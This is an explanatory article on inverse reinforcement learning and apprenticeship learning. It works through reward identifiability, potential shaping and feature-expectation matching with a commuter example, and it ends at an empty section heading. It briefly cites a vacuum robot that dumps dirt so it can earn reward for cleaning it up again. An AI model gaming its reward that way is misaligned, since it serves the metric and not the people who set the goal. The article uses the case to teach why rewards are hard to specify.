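# Inferring Human Preferences from a Fixed Number of Demonstrations: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Apprenticeship Learning

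## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from a record of what they do. In apprenticeship learning, a machine learns a task by watching someone perform it, then performs the task itself. In both, a human who knows the goal demonstrates and a machine observes. A car would be doing both if it recorded its owner's driving for a month, worked out how she trades speed against comfort, and then drove for her.

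Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a numerical score and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The field of inverse reinforcement learning began when *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) proposed starting from the behaviour and searching for the score. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, which is hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied methods for solving the problem, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the idea to learn tasks from an expert. Economists and psychologists already had a related theory, revealed preference, for inferring preferences from choices. According to AIhub's *Understanding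 the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), current work on eliciting preferences typically concerns single decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, possibly over very many situations.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A commuter drives to work every morning by either a quick route or a scenic one. A type 1 commuter values the quick route at 2 and the scenic route at 1, and a type 2 commuter has the reverse values. A machine will soon do the driving, but it has not been given the commuter's type.

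The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- A set of states $S$, the situations in which a choice arises. The commuter has only one that matters: at home, about to leave.
- A set of actions $A$. Hers are "quick" and "scenic".
- Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The word "Markov" means that this chance depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Whichever route the commuter takes, she is back at home the next morning.
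- A reward function $R(s, a)$, a numerical score that stands for what the human wants. For type 1, $R(\text{home}, \text{quick}) = 2$ and $R(\text{home}, \text{scenic}) = 1$.
- A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward loses weight for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, tomorrow's drive counts for 90% of today's.

A full definition adds a probability distribution over starting states. Many algorithms also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the machine can measure, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, the features $\phi$ might be the car's lane and whether it has just hit another car. The machine then only has to find the weights $w$.

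A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward that someone who follows it can expect, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

For a type 1 commuter with $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the quick route has a value of $2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + \dots = 20$, and always taking the scenic route has a value of 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The value of a single action, $Q^{*}(s, a)$, is the expected discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If the type 1 commuter takes the scenic route once and the quick route every morning after that, her total is $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$, which is 1 less than if she always takes the quick route.

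### The inverse problem

Russell defines the problem as finding the reward function that a person is optimising, given measurements of the person's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of their sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including their body. In an MDP, the machine is given the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function $R$. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains, a reinforcement learning algorithm maps a reward function to behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function from behaviour. Behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward function, since many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

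"Behaviour" can mean either a person's policy or demonstrations of it. A policy covers what the person would do in every state, including states that never came up while anyone was watching. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \dots$, and covers only the states that did come up. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume that the machine knows the human's whole policy. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which they called the more realistic case. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car joining a congested freeway. Nobody has a table of what drivers would do in every contingency, but there are datasets of recorded trajectories from real freeways.

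The word "optimising" also implies a strong assumption about the person. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this the demonstration-by-expert assumption, under which the human acts to collect the most reward, as if no machine were watching. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert tries to maximise a reward function, "without necessarily succeeding".

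### Why infer a reward instead of writing it down

Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could state the exact weights that a reward function for driving well would need. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. They granted that the goal may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a machine needs happiness defined as a function of the positions and speeds of cars. In practice, they reported, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point by asking students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

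Hand-written rewards can also seem reasonable but lead to bad behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Arora and Doshi give a milder example of a car merging onto a freeway that earns +1 for closing the gap in speed to the nearest car. It will learn to match speeds, but the reward doesn't penalize cutting in too close to the car behind.

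A machine could learn the human's policy directly, without inferring a reward function, as much of the older work on learning from demonstration did. The argument for inferring a reward function is that it transfers to new environments. If the road is slightly icier than it was during the demonstrations, the old policy may be useless, but the old reward function still describes what the driver cares about, and a planner can use it to compute a new policy. This assumes the machine has found a reward function that stays correct when the environment changes, which is a stronger requirement than fitting the demonstrations.

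Demonstrating a preference can also take more effort than stating it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that it is far easier to tell a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning than to make coffee at eight for several days while it watches. Parr doubts that inferring goals from demonstrations suits finance, where costs and rewards are already real quantities. The case for inference is strongest for tasks like driving, which people do well but have trouble describing.

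### Copying, performing and recovering

Research on learning from demonstrations has three different aims: to copy the human's actions, to perform as well as the human by the human's own standards, and to recover what the human wants. A machine can succeed at one of these and fail completely at another, as a small extension of the commuter's road map shows.

Suppose the quick route can cross a river by either of two equally fast bridges, one north and one south. The commuter is of type 1. Every morning while the machine watches, she takes the quick route over the north bridge.

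One machine infers that the quick route is worth 10 to her and the scenic route 0, and it always crosses by the south bridge. It fails to copy her, since it matches none of her recorded choices of bridge, and it fails to recover her values. It still performs as well as she did, earning her 2 every morning. The wrong values do no harm until something new has to be weighed against them. If a toll lowered the quick route's value to her by 1.5, she would switch to the scenic route, because the scenic route is worth 1 to her and the quick route would be worth only 0.5. The machine would stay on the quick route, because it would still value it at 8.5 and the scenic route at 0.

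Another machine copies the commuter's action in any situation where it has a record of her, and picks at random elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng used this rule, under the name "mimic the expert", as a baseline in their experiments. The machine reproduces all her recorded mornings perfectly, but it learns nothing about why she took the north bridge. When that bridge closes, it has no record to copy, so it picks between the south bridge and the scenic route with equal probability. This earns her 1.5 on average, where her own choice would have earned 2.

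A machine may also know her values exactly, 2 and 1, and still do worse than either because it doesn't know how to get her what she wants. If its map lacks the south bridge, then once the north bridge closes, it sends her by the scenic route every day and she gets a value of 1.

When people make mistakes, learning their goals can produce better results than copying their behavior. If the commuter turns onto the scenic route by mistake one morning in ten, she averages 1.9, and so does a machine that copies her exactly. A machine that has correctly learned her values and has a good map averages 2.

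Arora and Doshi discuss a way of measuring success for each aim, and each has a drawback. Comparing the learned reward function with the true one can mislead, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Comparing the two policies state by state can also mislead, because a difference in a single state may ruin the task. They favour comparing the policies' values, meaning how much less reward the learned policy earns than the human's under the true reward function. This requires knowing the true reward function, so the measure is only usable in tests where the experimenter has set it. The reward lost by acting on an estimate instead of the true reward function is also called regret.

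A machine that infers a person's goals must aim for the person to get what they value, rather than adopt those goals as its own. The inferred reward function specifies what the person values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot can easily learn from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to desire coffee for itself.

### The human's type

The commuter knows whether she is of type 1 or type 2, but the machine does not. The word "type" comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games whose players are unsure of such things as one another's payoffs, available strategies, or knowledge. Each player in his theory holds a probability distribution over the possibilities. Endriss (2024) explains in *Bayesian Games* that a player's type encodes all of that player's private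 information. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for everyone else's.

Learning from demonstrations fits this pattern, with only the human having private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it as a game in which human and machine share the human's reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. Only the human observes $\theta$, but both know the probabilities of its possible values beforehand. Their $\theta$ sets the reward function, but a type can include anything about the human that the machine does not know and that shapes behaviour. A commuter on the scenic route may like the scenery. She may also prefer the quick route but wrongly believe that roadworks have blocked it, or she may be careless at the junction. Or she may be too impatient to look for a better route, if finding one takes a week of wrong turns. The right way to help is different for each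 of these types. For example, the commuter who is wrong about the roadworks would be glad if the machine took the quick route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that $\theta$ doesn't change over time. No single value of $\theta$ describes a commuter who comes to love the scenery in the third week of observation.

### A fixed number of demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide apprenticeship learning into two phases. In the learning phase, the machine can gather evidence about $\theta$. In the deployment phase, it acts without supervision and gets no further observations of the reward. The evidence is therefore fixed at $m$ demonstrations of $L$ steps each. A machine that watches the commuter for four working weeks has $m = 4$ and $L = 5$, so it sees twenty choices in all.

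Increasing the number of demonstrations, $m$, adds fresh starts, possibly from new places, while increasing their length, $L$, shows more of the consequences of the human's earlier choices. Either number can be small. In a driving simulation, either Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The simulator recorded ten steps a second, so for each style $m$ was 1 and $L$ was 1,200. Discounting limits how long a demonstration needs to be for estimating a value. If no reward is larger than 1, everything after step $L$ adds at most $\gamma^{L}/(1-\gamma)$ to the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that falls below 0.1 after 44 steps.

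In the commuter example, a machine that has seen no demonstrations and assigns equal probability to the two types has an expected reward of 1.5 a morning from either route. It would get 2 if it knew her type, so learning her type is worth 0.5 a morning. If she never makes a mistake, one morning's demonstration reveals her type, and $m = L = 1$ is enough. But people do make mistakes. Under Boltzmann choice, a common model of them, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer but never impossible, so a single scenic morning could come from either type. If the machine has settled on the wrong type when the learning phase ends, the commuter loses 1 every morning, a discounted total of 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$, because there are no later demonstrations to correct the error.

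## Which goals fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data?

Seeing the commuter take the scenic route once can leave her type in doubt, but this doubt comes from chance, and a few more mornings would usually remove it. Suppose instead that she never makes a mistake and takes the quick route every day. Then we could watch her for any number of mornings without learning whether that route is worth 2 to her or 10, because she would behave identically in both cases. More data cannot distinguish between two reward functions that produce the same policy.

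To isolate that lasting doubt, suppose the machine has an endless record of the human's behaviour. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, if the record visits every state infinitely often, the share of visits to state $s$ on which the human takes action $a$ converges to $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the machine the human's whole policy. Counting where each action leads gives it the environment's transition probabilities. Assume also that the machine knows the discount factor and that the task goes on forever, since a fixed stopping point changes some of the results.

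### Rewards that make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a known policy optimal. They let the reward depend only on the state, so $R$ is a list with one number per state, and they relabelled the actions so that the human's choice in every state is called $a_1$. For each action $a$, the matrix $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state.

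The human always takes $a_1$, so the value of her policy is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. By the Bellman optimality condition, a policy is optimal exactly when the human could not gain, in any state, by taking some other action once and then going back to her policy. A single departure to action $a$ is worth $R + \gamma P_a V$, and keeping to the policy is worth $R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. The $R$ cancels, because she collects the reward of her present state whatever she does next. What remains, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides, is $P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V$ in every state. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which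 has to hold for every other action $a$:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

A case with two states shows how little this can pin down. Suppose the commuter's employer lets her work at home (state 1) or at the office (state 2), and each evening she decides where to spend the next day. Action 1 leads to the office from either place, and action 2 leads home. She always picks the office. From the office she collects $R_2$ every day, so $V_2 = R_2/(1-\gamma)$. From home she collects $R_1$ once and $R_2$ ever after, so $V_1 = R_1 + \gamma R_2/(1-\gamma)$. The matrices are

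$$P_{a_1} - P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so both rows of the condition come to $V_2 - V_1 \geq 0$. Subtracting the two values leaves $R_2 - R_1$, and the whole condition reduces to $R_2 \geq R_1$.

On a graph with $R_1$ on one axis and $R_2$ on the other, the rewards that fit the behaviour form a half-plane, which more observation would not shrink. It contains both (1, 2) and (0, 1000). Its edge is made up of the rewards that rate the two places equally, including the all-zero reward.

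Some of this ambiguity is mild. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes constant rewards, rescaled copies of one reward, and rewards that really differ but could each explain the behaviour. With only two states, all the rewards strictly inside the half-plane are rescaled and shifted copies of one another, so the same behaviour is best under all of them, however the transitions change. This is no longer true if the commuter has a library as a third place to work. If the commuter still goes to the office every day, the machine learns that the office is at least as good as either home or the library, but not how home compares with the library, which it would need to know if the office closed.

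Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The first is to choose the reward under which the human's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, with the size of rewards capped so that the margin can't grow forever. The second is to subtract from this margin a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules fit into a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

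In the home-and-office case, with rewards capped at 1 in either direction, the margin is $\gamma(R_2 - R_1)$ in each state. The programme returns −1 for home and +1 for the office if the penalty coefficient is below $2\gamma$, and zero for both if it is above. The programmer's choice of coefficient therefore determines whether the reward shows the strongest preference the cap allows or none at all, even though the commuter's behaviour is the same in either case. The rules produce one usable reward, but the strength of the preference in it is not evidence about her.

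### Potential shaping

Rewards that depend on actions, or on where an action leads, bring in another ambiguity. Give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then change the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ by adding

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. The human now gets credit on entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over an endless sequence of states the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

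$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's potential remains, and the human's actions cannot affect it. Every policy's value from $s$ therefore falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of policies does not change. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

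*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, because of the cancellation, no policy can raise its total by looping, even though every step of a loop may carry a positive shaping reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem about shaping in 1999, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward has the potential form, every policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it, whatever the transition probabilities and the original reward. This holds across environments because the added reward depends on the state that the human actually reaches. For any other added reward, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it.

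### The feasible reward set

Instead of picking one reward, a machine can keep all of them. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied this set and how errors in it carry over to new environments. For rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ it has an explicit description, which takes two lines to derive. In symbols, the value of an action is $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$. Solve for $r$, then add and subtract $V(s)$:

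$$r(s,a) = \underbrace{Q(s,a) - V(s)}_{\text{advantage}} + \underbrace{V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) V(s')}_{\text{shaping}}$$

The advantage is what the human gains by taking action $a$ instead of following her policy. It is zero for an action that she takes, because an optimal human takes only the best actions. For an action that she never takes, it can be zero or any negative number. The second part is potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$, averaged over the states the action may lead to. A reward belongs to the feasible set exactly when it has this form for some function $V$ and some advantages that follow those rules.

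Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the version of this result for tasks of fixed length. They remark that the goals that fit the behaviour depend on which actions the human ever takes, not on the exact probabilities, because an optimal human randomises only between equally good actions.

With home and office as the states and two choices in each, a reward function consists of four numbers. The feasible set also has four free numbers, a $V$ for each state and an advantage for each of the two choices the commuter avoids. Even if she is perfectly rational and we know her behaviour perfectly, we can only conclude that the two advantages are zero or below, which doesn't fix any of the four numbers.

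### What mistakes reveal

A commuter who sometimes errs gives more away. Cao and colleagues study an entropy-regularised human, who maximises her reward plus a bonus for variety. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads her probability over the actions. She ends up choosing each action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

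where $Q$ and $V$ now include the bonus. This is a Boltzmann-rational human with reliability $\beta = 1/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero she becomes the perfect optimiser of the previous paragraphs.

Taking logarithms turns her choice frequencies into advantages: $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. If she chooses the office on nine evenings in ten and home on the tenth, then the office is better for her by $\lambda \log 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. If the machine knows $\lambda$, it can calculate how much worse her mistakes are, which it could not do when she made none. Doubling both the reward and $\lambda$ leaves her behaviour unchanged, so without knowing $\lambda$ the machine cannot determine the scale of her rewards.

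The shaping part stays open. In their first theorem, Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ whatever, exactly one reward function has that policy as its optimum and $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

There is one free number per state, so the home-and-office case now has two free numbers instead of four. All the rewards that fit are shaped versions of one another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the converse, that shaping leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it lowers all the entropy-regularised action values in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$.

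The free $v$ reflects an ambiguity in $Q$. An action may have a high $Q$ because the commuter enjoys it now or because she wants what it leads to, and we can infer only the sum of the two from choice frequencies. Setting $v = 0$ everywhere in the formula gives a commuter who cares about each evening's decision and nothing after it. She fits the data as well as any other, and Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume this short-sightedness.

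### A second discount factor or a second environment

Present enjoyment and future prospects come apart when the weight on the future changes. Suppose the machine observes two commuters with the same rewards and the same $\lambda$, one with discount factor $\gamma$ and one with a lower discount factor $\tilde\gamma$. Let $x$ be how much more the patient one values being at the office than being at home, and let $y$ be the same gap for the impatient one. Neither is visible, but two combinations of them are:

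- When she is at home, the patient commuter's odds of choosing the office reflect the immediate rewards plus $\gamma x$. The impatient commuter's odds reflect the same immediate rewards plus $\tilde\gamma y$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards and leaves $E = \gamma x - \tilde\gamma y$.
- Each commuter's probability of choosing the office also differs between days at home and days at the office. On the logarithmic scale this difference reflects immediate rewards plus $x$ for one and plus $y$ for the other. Subtracting again leaves $D = x - y$.

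Solving the two equations in two unknowns gives $x = (E - \tilde\gamma D)/(\gamma - \tilde\gamma)$. This determines $v$ up to a constant, and the formula for $r$ then gives the rewards up to a constant, which is as precisely as behaviour alone can determine them.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two environments with the same states and actions, which may differ in discount factor, in transition probabilities or in both. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

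$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a shaping term. The definition therefore requires that no change to the reward, beyond a constant, can pass for shaping in both environments at once. If the pair meets it, then the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, or else show that no single reward explains both.

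This is a strong result, but it depends on strong assumptions. Both humans must have the same reward function, or one human must keep the same reward function across environments. Their behaviour must be optimal in the entropy-regularised sense, and $\lambda$ must be known, which leaves no uncertainty about how they err. The inference also requires both complete policies, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities.

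The environments must also differ in the right way, and two discount factors are not always enough. If no action leads back to a state, changing that state's potential adds the same amount to the reward for every action there, whatever the human's discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for recovering the reward, with a separate version for two experts in the same environment who differ only in discount factor.

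Wrong discount factors can fit the experts' behaviour as well as the right ones, yet produce a reward function that generalises badly to new tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests a small domain with two experts whose discount factors are unknown. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' policies. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

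An error in the transition probabilities can reverse an inference. In a simplified version of an example from Metelli and colleagues' 2023 paper, one action leads to place A slightly more often than to place B, and the other leads to each equally often. If reward depends only on the place, a human who takes the first action prefers A. But if the machine's estimates of that action's probabilities are slightly wrong, so that the action seems to favour B, the machine will infer that she prefers B.

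Near-failures matter as well. The formula for $x$ divides by $\gamma - \tilde\gamma$, so discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 multiply any error in the observed frequencies by about 100. Cao and colleagues make the same point about value-distinguishing pairs in general. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how strongly the optimal policy responds when the reward changes in a given direction. The machine needs many demonstrations where the response is weak, and no number is enough where it is zero, as it is for shaping and for rewards in states that nobody can reach. A machine with a fixed number of demonstrations may therefore also fail to learn the reward in directions where the response is very weak but not zero.

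### When the ambiguity does harm

This ambiguity mostly doesn't matter while the machine stays in the environment where it watched the human. Shaped versions of her reward have the same optimal policies as the original. The all-zero reward is useless for planning, but a machine that knows her whole policy could copy it instead.

Problems arise when the environment changes, which is the situation that made inferring a reward attractive. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a machine that will drive on city streets. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, warn that all rewards in the feasible set are equally plausible, and that planning with one other than the true reward can fail.

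A small example shows one such failure. When the commuter drives to the office, she can take a back road, which gets her there in one step with a reward of 5. Or she can take the motorway, which takes two steps, with a reward of 0 for heading to the motorway and 10 for driving on to the office. She gets no further reward after she arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the motorway is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from home, compared with 5 for the back road, so she takes the motorway.

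If the motorway has a potential of 10, and home and the office have a potential of 0, the reward for heading for the motorway rises by $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the reward for driving on from it falls by 10. Under the shaped reward, she seems to enjoy getting onto the motorway and to be indifferent to reaching the office from it. The last column of the table comes from setting the reward for a reference action in each state to zero, which is a common way of choosing one reward from many. Here the reference actions are heading for the motorway and driving on.

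| | True reward | Shaped reward | Reference actions at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the motorway | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Take the back road | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| Drive on to the office | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *Usual roads:* total by motorway | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| *Usual roads:* total by back road | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| *Slip road closed:* total from heading for the motorway forever | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| *Slip road closed:* total by back road | 5 | 5 | −4 |

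On the usual roads, the motorway is better by 4 in every column. A perfectly rational commuter therefore takes it every day under all three rewards. An entropy-regularised commuter with $\lambda = 1$ takes it on 98% of days under all three, so observing her mistakes does not help us tell the rewards apart either.

Then roadworks close the slip road, and anyone who heads for the motorway ends up back at home. The commuter would take the back road and get 5. A machine with the shaped reward counts a reward of 9, which she doesn't actually receive, every time it heads for the motorway, so it keeps driving to the closed slip road and back forever. A machine that set the reference actions to zero does the same, because it assigns −4 to the back road and 0 to going in circles. In both cases she never gets to work, and the regret is 5.

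The shaping theorem still holds, so no policy can profit from looping in any environment. But the machine had attached the 9 to the action rather than to reaching the motorway. If it had tied the credit to reaching the motorway, a drive that ended at home would have earned $\gamma\Phi(\text{home}) - \Phi(\text{home}) = 0$, and the machine would have chosen the back road. On the usual roads the action always reached the motorway, so the record could not show which was right. Choosing a reference action did not avoid the problem. Hao and colleagues observe that one must fix some normalisation before transferring a reward, but that does not make every normalisation true of the person.

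If the commuter never makes a mistake, seeing her drive once while the slip road is closed would rule out both wrong rewards, but it still wouldn't identify her reward function. The two road layouts differ only in where one action leads, and the potential of the office relative to the other two places remains undetermined, so the pair of layouts is not value-distinguishing.

Some changes to the environment are still harmless. If the commuter starts from a motorway service station, the roads work as before, so every shaped version of her reward still gives the right route. According to Villin and colleagues, a reward learned in one environment transfers to other environments where behaviour depends on sufficiently similar aspects of the reward. The machine therefore does not always need to identify the reward completely, but it needs information about which parts of the reward will affect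 behaviour in the new environment.

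## How can a machine match a demonstrator without learning the true goal?

If the commuter takes the quick route every day, we can't tell from any record of her trips whether that route is worth 2 or 10 to her. A machine that will drive her on the same roads may not need that number. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 method on this observation. It searches for behaviour that produces as much of each thing she might care about as her own driving did. Whatever weights she puts on those things, the machine's driving is then worth as much to her as her own.

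### Matching feature expectations

The method assumes a reward of the form $w \cdot \phi(s)$, with $k$ features that each lie between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the discounted sum:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] = w \cdot E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

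The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under $\pi$. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every $w$.

Suppose the commuter can also take a valley road to work, and she cares only about speed and scenery. The quick route scores 1 for speed and 0 for scenery, the scenic route scores 0 and 1, and the valley road scores 0.8 and 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking one route forever multiplies its scores by 10, so the feature expectations are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 6). A type 1 commuter cares twice as much about speed as about scenery, so her weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The valley road is worth 7.33 to her, the quick route 6.67 and the scenic route 3.33. She takes the valley road every day, and the machine can compute her feature expectations, $\mu_E = (8, 6)$, by adding up the features along her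 drives.

If the machine finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of hers, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \leq \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \leq \varepsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1. The bound holds for every admissible $w$, so the machine doesn't need to learn which one is the demonstrator's.

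The machine has to measure the right features. If the demonstrator also likes the valley road for a café that no feature records, the machine may match her speed and scenery on another road that doesn't pass the café. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features fail to capture in any state.

The machine can also match the demonstrator with a mixture of policies. Before it starts, it picks one policy at random, according to set weights, and follows that policy throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of the individual policies' feature expectations, so the machine can achieve any feature expectations between those of the policies it already has.

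### The max-margin algorithm

The machine needs a model of the environment and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find the best policy for any reward it is handed. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy $\pi^{(0)}$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the human beats every policy found so far by the widest margin: $t^{(i)} = \max_{\|w\|_2 \leq 1} \min_{j<i} w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$.
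3. If the margin is $\varepsilon$ or less, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it guesses a reward that would explain why the human acted as she did rather than in the ways the machine has tried so far. It resembles the margin rule that Ng and Russell used in 2000, but the limit now applies to the length of $w$, which turns the linear programme into a quadratic one. Support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, solve the same problem when they look for the widest gap between two sets of points. Here one set contains only the human's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the machine's policies.

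Suppose the machine starts the commuter example with the scenic route, so $\mu^{(0)} = (0, 10)$. Her feature expectations minus the scenic route's are $(8, 6) - (0, 10) = (8, -4)$. The weights that give the widest margin, 8.94, point in the same direction as this difference, so $w^{(1)} = (0.89, -0.45)$. According to this first guess, she likes speed and dislikes scenery. Under these weights the quick route scores 8.9, the valley road 4.5 and the scenic route −4.5, so the machine adds the quick route to its list, with $\mu^{(1)} = (10, 0)$.

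In the second iteration, the weights must give her a higher score than both routes. The mixture of (0, 10) and (10, 0) nearest to her point, (8, 6), is (6, 4), which puts 60% on the quick route. The best weights point from (6, 4) to (8, 6), which gives $w^{(2)} = (0.71, 0.71)$ and a margin of 2.83. With these weights, the valley road scores 9.9 and the other two routes score 7.1 each. The machine adds the valley road, the margin falls to zero, and the algorithm stops.

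The machine drives exactly as she does, but its last guess at her goal is wrong. It weighs speed and scenery equally, while she cares twice as much about speed. If the valley road closed, she would take the quick route, but a machine planning with those weights would rate the quick and scenic routes equally. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, not on recovering the reward.

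When the algorithm stops, it returns a list of policies. For any admissible $w$, at least one policy on the list does as well as the human to within $\varepsilon$, though which one depends on $w$. Abbeel and Ng suggest that either a person inspects the policies and picks one, or the machine computes the mixture that comes closest to $\mu_E$. That mixture never needs more than $k + 1$ policies.

### The projection variant and the number of iterations

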